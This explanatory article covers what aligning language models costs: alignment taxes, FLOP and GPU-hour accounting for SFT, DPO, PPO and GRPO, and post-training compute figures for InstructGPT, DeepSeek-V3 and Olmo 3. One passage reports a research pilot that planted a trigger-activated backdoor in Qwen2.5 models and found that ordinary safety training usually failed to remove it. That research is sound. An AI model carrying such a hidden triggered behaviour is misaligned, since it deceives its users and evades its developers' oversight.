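# Measuring the cost of alignment techniques: compute, human annotation and scaling

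## What counts as the cost of aligning a model?

Alignment techniques are the training steps and safeguards that make an AI model behave as its developers and users intend. They cost money, but much of their cost is in computing time, hours of human judgment, months of delay, and sometimes a loss of ability in the finished model. Researchers call any extra cost of an aligned model over an unaligned one an alignment tax. Its size depends heavily on which costs they count and what they compare the aligned model with.

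### From raw model to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the developer feeds a large body of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word fragment well. The resulting base model continues text and does little else. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" (an example from Lambert's 2026 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Everything that turns it into an assistant happens afterwards, in post-training.

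The standard example is InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe, which Lambert still treats as canonical.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, chose them with a screening test and had them write example answers, which GPT-3 then learned to imitate. The dataset held about 13,000 training prompts, some written by contractors and the rest typed by customers into OpenAI's public test interface. At this step OpenAI paid mostly for writing and for the time researchers spent drafting instructions, training the contractors and answering their questions in a shared chat room. It paid nothing for the writing of the customers' prompts, but a university group without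 customers could not save money this way.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers implies $K(K-1)/2$ preference comparisons (judgments that one of two answers to the same prompt is better), so nine answers yield 36. But the comparisons within one ranking overlap heavily, and the next model in the pipeline overfitted when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were independent. A count of comparisons can therefore overstate how much separate human judgment a developer paid for.

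The reward model learns from the comparisons to score answers. If two answers score $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices. This step needs compute but no further labels. OpenAI kept the compute down by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

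In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model then writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for straying far from the SFT model limits how much the training can exploit flaws in the reward model. The roughly 31,000 prompts for this step had no human labels, so the expense is compute. RLHF uses more compute per prompt than SFT because the model has to generate its own answers while three other models run beside it: the reward model, a frozen copy of the SFT model for the penalty, and a model that estimates expected reward. Contractors then compared the finished models, and their wages for this evaluation are easy to leave out when adding up costs.

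Two later techniques cut steps out of this sequence. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the preference comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. This saves compute and engineering work, but developers still need the comparisons and normally still run SFT first, so the cost of labelling stays the same. With AI feedback, a model judges which answer is better. This removes most of the contractors' wages for that step, but adds compute for the judge and some human work to write its criteria and check its verdicts. Developers can keep the reward model and reinforcement learning, or use the AI's judgments in DPO and skip both.

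Post-training recipes in 2026 are longer. Lambert describes laboratories that train separate specialist models for different skills, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then distil them into one model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra drew on more than ten such specialists. Much of this work goes into skills such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. It is not obvious that this work counts as alignment, so a figure for all of post-training can't be used as the cost of alignment without an argument about which stages to include.

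### The alignment tax

The broad definition compares the cost of an aligned system with that of building an unaligned alternative. markovial, in *Alignment Tax*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, warns that the word "tax" can mislead, since it covers developer time, compute and lost performance as well as money. The entry describes two extremes. With no tax, alignment doesn't reduce performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, alignment makes the system useless, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Real cases presumably fall in between. The entry also credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between getting developers to accept the tax and doing research to lower it.

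Experimental papers mostly use the term more narrowly, for lost ability. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to drops they saw on public tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and French-to-English translation. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) turns this usage into a formula:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $\Phi$ is the score on some general test suite, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the same model after safety training. The result depends on the suite. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) lists losses on reasoning tests, in calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and in output diversity, and there is no reason to expect these losses to be correlated. Two papers that report "the alignment tax" may therefore have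 measured quite different things.

In December 2022, Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team, gave a fuller classification in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post in his newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A performance tax is the drop in capability from the pretrained model to the aligned one, which he prefers to express as the extra compute needed to make up the loss. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model. For InstructGPT, this meant a codebase, hiring and managing labellers, compute and researchers' time, and he guessed that it came to 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one.

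The delay arises because most of the steps must be done in order. Leike lists seven: collecting prompts, collecting demonstrations, SFT, collecting comparisons, training reward models, reinforcement learning and human evaluation. Contractors cannot compare a model's answers until a model has produced them, and reinforcement learning cannot start until there is a reward model. Each step also needs debugging. The pipeline took OpenAI about 9 months for GPT-3. By the time of the post, Leike estimated that OpenAI could get a pretty good model within 3 months because it could reuse much of the data and code.

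Those figures are now dated, and newer ones measure something slightly different. For Olmo 3 Think 32B, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025, Lambert reproduces the developers' account of the training time: about two days for SFT, several days for DPO (mostly because the computing cluster was unstable) and about five days for reinforcement learning. The team then continued its best run for another 21 days to produce version 3.1. These times cover only final runs with an established recipe, so comparing them with Leike's 9 months doesn't show how much the delay has shrunk. Leike doubted that reusing a pipeline would keep reducing the delay. He argued that more capable models will at some point need new techniques, particularly once people struggle to judge the models' work.

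Estimating the cost of delay also requires an assumption about demand, because a delay loses revenue only if customers would have paid for the unaligned model in the meantime. That is doubtful for a raw base model but seems quite likely for a model that lacks only its final round of safety training.

A developer can also reduce one of Leike's taxes by increasing another. Ouyang and colleagues eliminated most of their performance losses by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. This lowered the performance tax but raised the development tax somewhat, because it took additional training compute. A report that gives only one of these taxes will make the method look better or worse than it is, depending on which one it gives.

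### Costs that recur and costs that grow

A developer pays some of these costs once and reuses the result, but pays others for each model and still others for every query.

Finding a recipe that works falls in the first group, and it can be the largest item. Lambert estimates that developing a recipe easily takes 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few training runs. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, took on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on small models to develop. Developers have since applied it to the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and SmolLM models. It is reasonable either to count all the experiments toward the first model or to spread them over every model that benefited, but the first method gives a far higher cost of alignment.

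Unlike one-off costs, per-query costs grow with use. Suppose the one-off costs come to $F$ and a safeguard adds $v$ to each query. Over $Q$ queries the total is $F + vQ$, or $F/Q + v$ per query. As $Q$ grows, $F/Q$ approaches zero while $v$ stays the same. To take made-up numbers, a training step costing \$1 million and a filter costing a tenth of a cent per query cost the same at a billion queries, and the filter is cheaper only below that volume. Fine-tuning does not in itself make a model more expensive to run, because it changes the values of the parameters but not their number. It can do so indirectly, however. RLHF tends to make answers longer, as Lambert notes, and longer answers take more compute.

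Only some of these costs grow with model size. OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. The compute for SFT and reinforcement learning grows roughly in proportion to the parameter count, but the larger models didn't need more work from contractors, and OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three sizes. This fits Leike's judgment that most of the development cost was independent of size, and that a model ten times smaller or larger would have taken a similar effort to align. He added that in practice spending probably rises with size, because a developer that has invested more in a large model can justify a larger team to align it. Larger alignment budgets for larger models would therefore not be enough to show that larger models need them.

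### Compared with what, and how well aligned?

An alignment tax is a difference, so any estimate of it needs a stated baseline, as does any estimate of the benefit. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. That figure fell to 71% when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 an introductory text that made it more likely to follow instructions. Two of the researchers had found the text in a contest in which each spent an hour trying out candidates. About two hours of work, plus a slightly longer input on every query, thus closed a noticeable part of the gap that training had opened between the two models.

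The choice of baseline can even determine whether the measured cost is positive or negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, so Leike considers the performance tax on their tasks clearly negative. InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on some reading-comprehension and translation tests. In the single-author preprint *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) cites earlier work in which models below about 10 billion parameters lost some ability after RLHF, while models of 13 and 52 billion improved. All of these comparisons use a raw pretrained model as the baseline. A company tempted to skimp on safety would instead compare its aligned model with one that had all of the helpfulness training and none of the refusals, and Leike concedes that the customers' preference does not capture the cost of content restrictions.

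Percentages need the same care, because a tax can sound prohibitive even when it applies to only a small part of the budget. In one of Leike's examples, alignment work that would otherwise cost 1% of a new system's development budget carries a tax of 1,000%, which brings its total cost to 11% of the budget.

A cost figure also has to state the level of alignment achieved, which papers leave out too often. The formula above has no term for how much safer the second model is, so training that changed nothing would get a perfect score of zero. Suppose that one method costs 10 units and cuts the rate of harmful answers from 20% to 10%, while another costs 30 units and cuts it to 2%. The first is cheaper both in total and per percentage point, but that doesn't make it more efficient for a developer who needs 2%. It doesn't reach that rate, and nobody knows what it would cost to get it there, or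 whether it can get there at all.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the SFT model was the least toxic of those they tested on a set of prompts chosen to draw out toxic text. It also needs neither comparisons nor reinforcement learning, so it would look like the best choice if judged on toxicity alone. But the contractors liked its answers least, and the researchers suspected that it was producing very short or degenerate ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations go wrong, recommends measuring safety, fit to preferences and usefulness together, which would reveal this kind of problem.

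Any single result also captures only one point in training. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) used SFT and DPO to train Qwen, an open model family from Alibaba, to give less weight to power as a value, and examined six checkpoints from each method. At every checkpoint, the researchers plotted the intended change against the side effects on the model's values as a whole, which is what they call a tax. This relationship developed differently under the two methods, so a difference between one checkpoint from each could be due as much to when training stopped as to the methods.

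Canale's remedy is to fix the target first. He defines an "alignment burden" as the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model from a stated starting point to a stated safety target, and he would measure lost capability at that same target. Under this definition, a method that does not reach the target has no measurable burden. In a pilot on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. When the training used the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor. Safety training without knowledge of the trigger failed to remove it at four of the five model sizes, so for those four the experiment measured the resources used in the attempt but not the amount needed to succeed.

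## How is the compute of an alignment method counted?

Canale's alignment burden has to be stated for a particular resource. Compute is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Anyone can estimate FLOP from the size of the model and the amount of text, without access to the developer's machines. The estimate shows fairly well which steps of a method require the most arithmetic, but it can be a very poor guide to how long the method takes or what the hardware costs, particularly for reinforcement learning.

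### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, it processes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. Almost all of this computation is multiplication by the model's parameters. Each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ FLOP per token, or $2ND$ for $D$ tokens.

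Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Every layer needs two calculations here, each about as large as its forward calculation. One gives the effect of the layer's inputs on the error, which the layer before it needs in turn. The other gives the effect of the layer's own parameters. The backward pass therefore costs about $4ND$, and a training step costs

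$$2ND + 4ND = 6ND$$

The $2N$ formula leaves out most of the work of attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) includes it. In a model with $L$ layers of width $d$, attention over a text of $C$ tokens adds about $2LCd$ FLOP per token to the forward pass. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of width 4,096, that is less than 2% extra at 1,000 tokens. At 65,000 tokens it is about as large as $2N$, so the formula is much more accurate for short answers than for long agent sessions.

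### One prompt, four methods

For a model with 8 billion parameters and answers of 1,000 tokens, $ND$ is $8 \times 10^{12}$, ignoring the length of the prompt.

SFT holds one model and trains it on one example answer, at a cost of $6ND$.

DPO trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, which takes $12ND$ per pair. It also needs a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, because its objective depends on how much the probability of each answer has changed since training began. The reference model makes one forward pass over each answer, which adds $4ND$, for a total of $16ND$ per pair.

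PPO uses four models: the policy being trained, a reference model, a reward model, and a value model (or critic), which estimates expected reward. The policy first generates an answer ($2ND$). The reference, reward and value models then process it ($6ND$ for all three), and the policy and value model each take a training step ($12ND$ for both). If all four models are the same size, the total is $20ND$.

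If the reward and value models have $M$ parameters each, the total compute is $10(N+M)D$. With InstructGPT's 175-billion-parameter policy and 6-billion-parameter reward model, and a 6-billion-parameter value model, PPO would take about $10.3ND$, roughly half the $20ND$ it takes when all the models are the same size.

GRPO has no value model. It generates several answers to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Each answer takes $2ND$ FLOPs to generate, $4ND$ to run through the reference and reward models, and $6ND$ to train on, so eight answers take $96ND$.

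| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Answers per prompt | FLOP per prompt | Relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | policy | none | 1 | $6ND = 4.8 \times 10^{13}$ | 1 |
| DPO | policy | reference | 2 | $16ND = 1.28 \times 10^{14}$ | 2.7 |
| PPO | policy, value | reference, reward | 1 | $20ND = 1.6 \times 10^{14}$ | 3.3 |
| GRPO | policy | reference, reward | 8 | $96ND = 7.7 \times 10^{14}$ | 16 |

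GRPO uses almost five times as much compute as PPO per prompt, but 40% less per answer. The compute needed to reach a given quality also depends on how many prompts or answers each method needs, which these figures don't include.

### What the count leaves out

The table assumes a single update per answer, but PPO implementations often go over the same batch several times. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore multiplies the training term by the number of passes. If the value model also trains on every pass, four passes raise PPO's compute from $20ND$ to $56ND$. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reports times for a model learning to write mathematical proofs. Generating and checking a batch of 512 attempts took about 120 seconds and each update pass about 70, so going from one pass to three increased the total step time from 190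 to 330 seconds.

Many implementations also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them in the backward pass, which can add another $2ND$ to a training step. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, $N$ should be the number of active parameters, although the inactive ones still take up memory.

The table also assumes that DPO's two answers already exist, which matters more for comparisons. Suppose instead that the model writes eight answers, an equally large reward model scores them, and DPO trains on the best and the worst. Generating and scoring the answers then takes $32ND$ and training takes $16ND$. The total of $48ND$ is three times DPO's figure in the table and half of GRPO's. GRPO drops to $80ND$ if a program checks the answers instead of a reward model, but the FLOP count then leaves out the resources needed to run the program.

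Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) report very different ratios in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*. Their method re-ranks existing preference data during DPO, so the model doesn't have to generate new answers. They put the overhead at 1.0 for SFT, 2.0 for ordinary DPO, 2.1 for their own method and 688.3 for an online version of DPO that generates eight new answers per prompt. They claim their method reduces overhead about 300-fold compared with the online version.

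Their figure for DPO is below the 2.7 in the table because they count the doubled data but not the reference model. The 688.3 comes almost entirely from the compute they count for generation. With a prompt of 128 tokens and a maximum length of 512, they add up the length of the text at each of the 384 steps, as if the model reprocessed the whole text for each new token. They report 256 full-length forward passes per answer, although their printed formula gives about 240. Eight answers therefore count as 2,048 passes, compared with three for an SFT step.

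Generation software normally avoids the rereading by storing intermediate results for the earlier tokens in a key-value cache. Each new token then takes about $2N$ FLOP, and a whole answer takes about as much as one forward pass. The $2ND$ for generation in the PPO and GRPO estimates applies only with such a cache. With it, online DPO takes the $48ND$ above, which is 8 times the compute of SFT, and the advantage that Deng and colleagues claim shrinks to roughly three- or fourfold. Their advantage in running time is probably larger, because generation is slow for the number of FLOP it takes.

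Other papers count trained models. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) presents a method for training under safety constraints that needs two trained models, where most earlier methods needed three. This count is useful for estimating memory but is a poor measure of compute, because the algorithm repeats the second training in each of $K$ rounds and the number of models is two whether $K$ is 1 or 10.

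### Why five units give different answers

Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, showed that common measures of efficiency can rank the same models in opposite orders. A model that reuses one set of parameters in every layer looks efficient by parameter count but inefficient by FLOPs, and the reverse is true of a model that uses only a small part of a very large network for each token. They concluded that no single measure is enough, and that researchers can misrepresent a model's efficiency, perhaps without knowing it, by reporting only the favourable measures.

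The compute of an alignment method is commonly measured in five units. FLOP measure the amount of arithmetic. GPU-hours are the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they run. Elapsed time is how long the team waits. Peak memory is the most memory a run needs at any moment, which determines whether it fits on the available hardware. Dollars measure everything that has to be paid for.

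FLOP and GPU-hours diverge mainly because of generation. To generate one token, a GPU reads every parameter from memory and does only two operations with each. With two-byte parameters, that is one FLOP per byte read, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). By the guide's hardware figures, Nvidia's H100 can do almost 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte, so a GPU generating a single answer spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

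In the worked example, the parameters fill 16 GB and an H100 reads 3.35 TB per second, so generating an answer of 1,000 tokens takes at least 4.8 seconds. A training step on that answer needs three times as many FLOP, but it would take about 0.12 seconds at 40% of the chip's top speed, which is the guide's minimum target for training.

Generating many answers at once saves a lot of time because each read of the parameters serves all of them, but generation still tends to take the most time. In the baseline GRPO run in *SetGRPO* (2026), a step took 82 seconds, with 48 for generation, 18 for grading and 16 for everything else, including the update. Counted in FLOP, generation would be a sixth of GRPO's compute and the update half. *Slow-Fast Policy Optimization* (2025) cites a share of more than 70% for generation. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about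 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours for agents that use the command line.

A model also has to write an answer one token after another, however many GPUs it runs on. If the update waits for the whole batch, processors that finish early sit idle until the longest answer is done. Answer length can affect the time per step more than model size does. In *AAPO* (2025), a GRPO step took 567 seconds for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 299 seconds for one with 7 billion on the same hardware. The smaller model's answers averaged about 3,000 tokens and the larger one's about 700, so $ND$ was slightly lower for the slower run. *AAPO* used a basic generation routine, and faster software would probably have narrowed the gap.

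Besta and colleagues describe systems that shorten the wait by scoring finished answers while the model is still writing the longer ones, which uses additional memory. Wei and colleagues shortened it for their command-line agents by letting generation run ahead of the updates, so some training answers came from a version of the model up to four updates old.

Elapsed time grows much more slowly than FLOP as models get larger. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports GRPO runs on 64 H100s that took 61 hours for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 90 hours for one with 9 billion. The larger model has 11 times as many parameters but took only about one and a half times as long. The hours include judging the answers and moving data, and part of that work presumably doesn't depend on the size of the trained model.

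The number of generated answers is another popular proxy for compute, and it isn't much more reliable. In one GRPO variant in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, doubling the answers nearly doubled the hours, from 93 to 173 for the largest model. The method in *QLPO* (2026) also generates twice as many answers as ordinary GRPO, but its training time changed by only −8% to +16% across five models. It trains on a selected subset of the answers, and they get shorter as training goes on.

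Ranking the methods by memory gives yet another order. A frozen model needs memory for little more than its parameters, which take up 16 GB in the worked example. A model in training needs about 16 bytes per parameter in a common setup, or 128 GB, to hold the parameters, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages. Before processing any text, SFT therefore needs 128 GB, DPO 144, GRPO 160 and PPO 288. PPO needs the most memory, although GRPO uses by far the most FLOPs per prompt. Developers can reduce the memory needed by moving frozen models out of GPU memory when they are idle, or by choosing a smaller value model. *SPPO* (2026), for example, pairs a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 1.5-billion-parameter value model.

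Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves much more memory than compute. It freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices alongside them, which reduces the memory needed from 128 GB to a little over 16 GB. Training still requires the full forward pass and the half of the backward pass that carries the error from layer to layer. LoRA skips only the half that computes changes to the original parameters, so a training step falls from $6ND$ to about $4ND$ operations. It doesn't reduce the compute needed for generation.

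In practice, LoRA can even be slower. *DART-ES* (2026) compares its own method with GRPO, with and without LoRA, on four 32 GiB GPUs. The method took 15–50% less time per step than plain GRPO and 42–74% less than GRPO with LoRA. It used 21–51% less memory than plain GRPO, but only 7–41% less than GRPO with LoRA. LoRA therefore probably reduced GRPO's memory use but lengthened its steps.

A saving reported for one part of a training step can also overstate the saving for the whole step. *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) reports that its method lowers GRPO's peak memory by 21–24% and its update time by 7–21%, and states that the timing excludes generation. If the update took about a fifth of the step, as in the *SetGRPO* baseline, the whole step would be only about 1–4% shorter.

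The dollar cost depends on all of the above and on prices. A method that fits on cheaper GPUs may need more GPU-hours and still cost less. The price of a run also changes with the hardware generation. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that each new generation of Nvidia GPUs produces about 25% more tokens per second at a fixed cost per token. Wei and colleagues list expenses that GPU-hours leave out: sandboxes (isolated environments where agents can run commands), calls to outside tools and services, and language models used as judges.

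GPU-hours can be counted in two ways. The hours in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* are elapsed time on a full allocation of 64 GPUs, which is close to what a team renting a cluster would pay for. Wei and colleagues estimate only the GPU time that each part of the system needs. Dividing one kind of figure by the other would not give a buyer a useful cost comparison.

### Measurements on the same hardware

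*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) is the closest match to the worked example. It applies SFT, DPO and GRPO to the same extraction tasks, with eight answers per prompt for GRPO. Three passes through the data would take an estimated 11.0 hours for SFT and 32.6 hours for DPO, each on one H100. The ratio is 3.0, close to the 2.7 from the FLOP count. GRPO takes about 80 hours on two to four H100s. That is 7 times as long as SFT and 15 to 29 times as many GPU-hours, compared with a ratio of 16 in the FLOP count.

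The agreement is closer than one would expect, given how inefficiently generation uses hardware. It may be partly luck, because SFT and DPO also used the hardware inefficiently, processing one example at a time on each GPU.

PPO and GRPO differ less in running time than in FLOP. On two GPUs, *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) measured 14.10 minutes per batch for PPO, 12.85 for GRPO and 11.79 for an iterative form of SFT. PPO took 10% longer than GRPO, whereas the FLOP count per answer would suggest 67%. The gap in time is probably smaller because the methods share the slowest step, generation, and differ only in the rest.

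*OR Else* (2026) found that PPO ran faster than GRPO but used more GPU memory (5.5–6 GB against about 4 GB). The paper cautions against generalizing from either result. GRPO used less GPU memory because its runs kept most of the reward model in ordinary computer memory and limited answers to 64 tokens. The available memory also allowed only two answers per prompt.

Timings from different hardware are misleading for ranking methods. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025), DPO with LoRA took 150 minutes on an A40, while PPO took 106 minutes for the same dataset on an A100, a much faster card.

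*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) uses a fairer design to compare DPO and GRPO on eight A100s. It counts generating and scoring the training images as part of DPO's compute, along with the training itself, and gives the two methods almost equal time, 2.99 hours for DPO and 2.92 for GRPO.

Time per step also doesn't show how many steps a method needs. *Slow-Fast Policy Optimization* needed 3.2 to 4.9 times fewer generated answers than GRPO to reach GRPO's best accuracy, but was only 2.6 to 4.2 times faster. *SPPO*, a variant of PPO that uses one answer per prompt, reached its best average score in about 22 hours, while GRPO and the other baselines took longer to reach similar scores or levelled off below them. Both papers introduce the faster method. Dehghani and colleagues warn that a rival method may catch up once someone tunes it for speed, and that a method that reaches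 one level of quality faster may not reach a slightly higher level faster.

Wei and colleagues address part of this problem by varying the batch size, here the number of answers per update. They gave PPO and GRPO the same training objective, so the methods differed mainly in how they judged whether an answer was better than expected. For command-line agents built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, PPO with 128 answers per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 H100 GPU-hours to GRPO's 342. With 2,048 answers per update, the two methods tied on quality, and GRPO used 18–29% less compute. In the mathematics experiments, PPO also did better with the smallest batches, while GRPO led or tied with the largest.

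Their explanation is that a value model makes each update less noisy, so PPO needs fewer answers, but it also introduces errors that averaging over more answers can't remove. GRPO, which has no value model, avoids those errors but needs large batches to average out the noise. Once the batches are large enough, a value model mostly adds compute with little benefit.

The GPU-hours exclude the sandboxes' processor time. Including it would add to PPO's advantage in the comparison of 128 answers with 512, because sandbox time would grow roughly in proportion to the batch size. However, the results for agents come from one training run per setting, and PPO's value model had prior training and had access to the tests that graded each task. The crossover point could well be different for a developer without such tests, or for a model of another size.

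## How much compute has alignment training used?

The final training runs for InstructGPT took about 1.8% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT on the largest model and 60 for reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. By the $6ND$ formula, GPT-3's pretraining corresponds to about 300 billion tokens and the SFT run to about 400 million. The share is small mainly because the alignment stages used much less text.

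The figure leaves out the reward model's training, the evaluation of the finished models and every run that OpenAI discarded. Training the small reward model can't have added much compute, but the discarded runs could have. Ouyang and colleagues write that data collection and compute, experiments included, cost "a fraction" of what GPT-3 did, but they give no number, so the fraction could be large.

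In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike gives a "pretty rough" guess that alignment cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. That is 3 to 11 times the 1.8% compute share, but it also includes wages and researchers' time. His percentage is also of a larger total, because developing GPT-3 must have taken experiments as well as the final training run. Subtracting 1.8% from his range therefore doesn't give the cost of the labels and staff.

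### What developers have published since

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the GPU-hours for each main stage of training a large Chinese open model. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) give a much finer breakdown for Olmo 3. Olmo 3 comes in two sizes and two variants: Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which writes out long reasoning first. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) has a list similar to DeepSeek's for a model aimed at Indian languages.

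The table below covers only the runs that led to the released models. Both Olmo variants start from the same SFT run on reasoning examples, so the table counts that run's hours for each.

| Model | Unit | Pretraining | Post-training | Post-training stages | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT 175B (2022) | petaflop/s-days | 3,640 | 64.9 | SFT, PPO | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | H800 GPU-hours | 2,664,000 | 5,000 | SFT, reinforcement learning | 0.2% |
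| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B (2025) | H100 GPU-hours | 234,475 | 6,578 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 2.8% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) | H100 GPU-hours | 234,475 | 12,455 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 32B (2025) | H100 GPU-hours | 1,050,287 | 25,198 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 2.4% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B (2025) | H100 GPU-hours | 1,050,287 | 114,631 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | 10.9% |
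| Indic-first model (2026) | H200 GPU-hours | about 35,300, continued pretraining only | about 18,000 | SFT, reinforcement learning | not comparable |

The table has no closed model after InstructGPT. Morrison and colleagues say that model developers report almost none of the environmental costs of post-training and development. Much of the post-training in the later rows also teaches mathematics and coding, so these shares are upper limits on the share used for alignment in any narrow sense.

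DeepSeek-V3's 5,000 GPU-hours amount to about two and a half hours on the company's cluster of 2,048 GPUs. The figure is probably so low because DeepSeek-V3 learned during post-training from the reasoning of the DeepSeek-R1 series, which needed its own training. R1 in turn started from V3's base model and reused some of V3's SFT data, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Since each project drew on the other, any division of the compute between them is somewhat arbitrary.

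The Indic-first model's post-training compute looks high relative to its pretraining compute for a different reason. Its developers continued pretraining an existing model, so someone else had already done most of the pretraining. SFT took 17,205 GPU-hours and reinforcement learning took 763. For Olmo 3 Think 32B, by contrast, reinforcement learning took more than five times as many GPU-hours as SFT.

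### One model, three shares

Alignment compute as a share of pretraining is six times as large for Olmo 3 Think 32B as for InstructGPT, but most of the difference probably comes from the unit of measurement rather than from growth since 2022. Reinforcement learning for the Olmo model processed 18.7 billion tokens, or 0.34% of the 5.5 trillion in pretraining, but took 9% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, which is about 27 times as much GPU time per token.

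The cause is generation, as in the smaller experiments. The model's answers averaged over 10,000 tokens, and generating them took about eight times as long as the training step that followed. Morrison and colleagues found that the GPUs doing the training were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for answers. They also found that, leaving out the shared SFT, post-training Think 32B took 13.5 times as many GPU-hours as post-training Instruct 32B, but 17 times as much energy. GPUs that generate answers draw about 600 watts, and the mostly idle training GPUs draw 130 to 220 watts.

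A rough FLOP count gives a much smaller share. Generating a token and training on it takes about $8N$ FLOP, so reinforcement learning comes to a little under 0.5% of pretraining. The two SFT runs, at 22 billion tokens each, add about 0.8%, or twice that if the model went through the data twice. The post-training of Olmo 3 Think 32B therefore took about 1–2% of the FLOP used in pretraining, much like InstructGPT's. InstructGPT's share would presumably have been higher than 1.8% in GPU-hours, since PPO also involves generating answers.

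A third measure is calendar time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32B model took about 47 days of pretraining and related stages and 9 days of post-training on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. Post-training therefore took 19% as long as everything before it. The paper's cost estimate of \$2.75 million assumes \$2 per GPU-hour for the whole cluster throughout, although many jobs used only part of it. DPO, for example, ran on 64 GPUs per job.

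All these shares also depend on when the developer stopped training. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 21 extra days of reinforcement learning behind Olmo 3.1 Think used 224 GPUs. That is about 113,000 GPU-hours, more than the 95,900 that Morrison and colleagues list for all the reinforcement learning of Think 32B. If the 95,900 figure excludes the extra days, adding them would raise the share from 11% to about 22%.

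A shortage of compute can also cut a run short. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes post-training a 405-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs. The team ended reinforcement learning early for lack of compute and thought more training might have helped. It ran short even though its value model had only 8 billion parameters, which should have cut the FLOP per answer by about 40% compared with a full-size one. A published total of this kind shows how much compute a developer had available or chose to use, which may be well below the amount at which more training stops helping.

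### The experiments behind the final runs

Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million GPU-hours for Olmo 3 across both model sizes. Of these, 82% went to development (trial runs, failed runs, searches for good settings and tests of different data) rather than the final runs.

| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074,452 | 1,284,762 | 68.5% |
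| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,481,054 | 62,183 | 97.5% |
| SFT | 299,635 | 21,293 | 92.9% |
| DPO | 67,269 | 1,947 | 97.1% |
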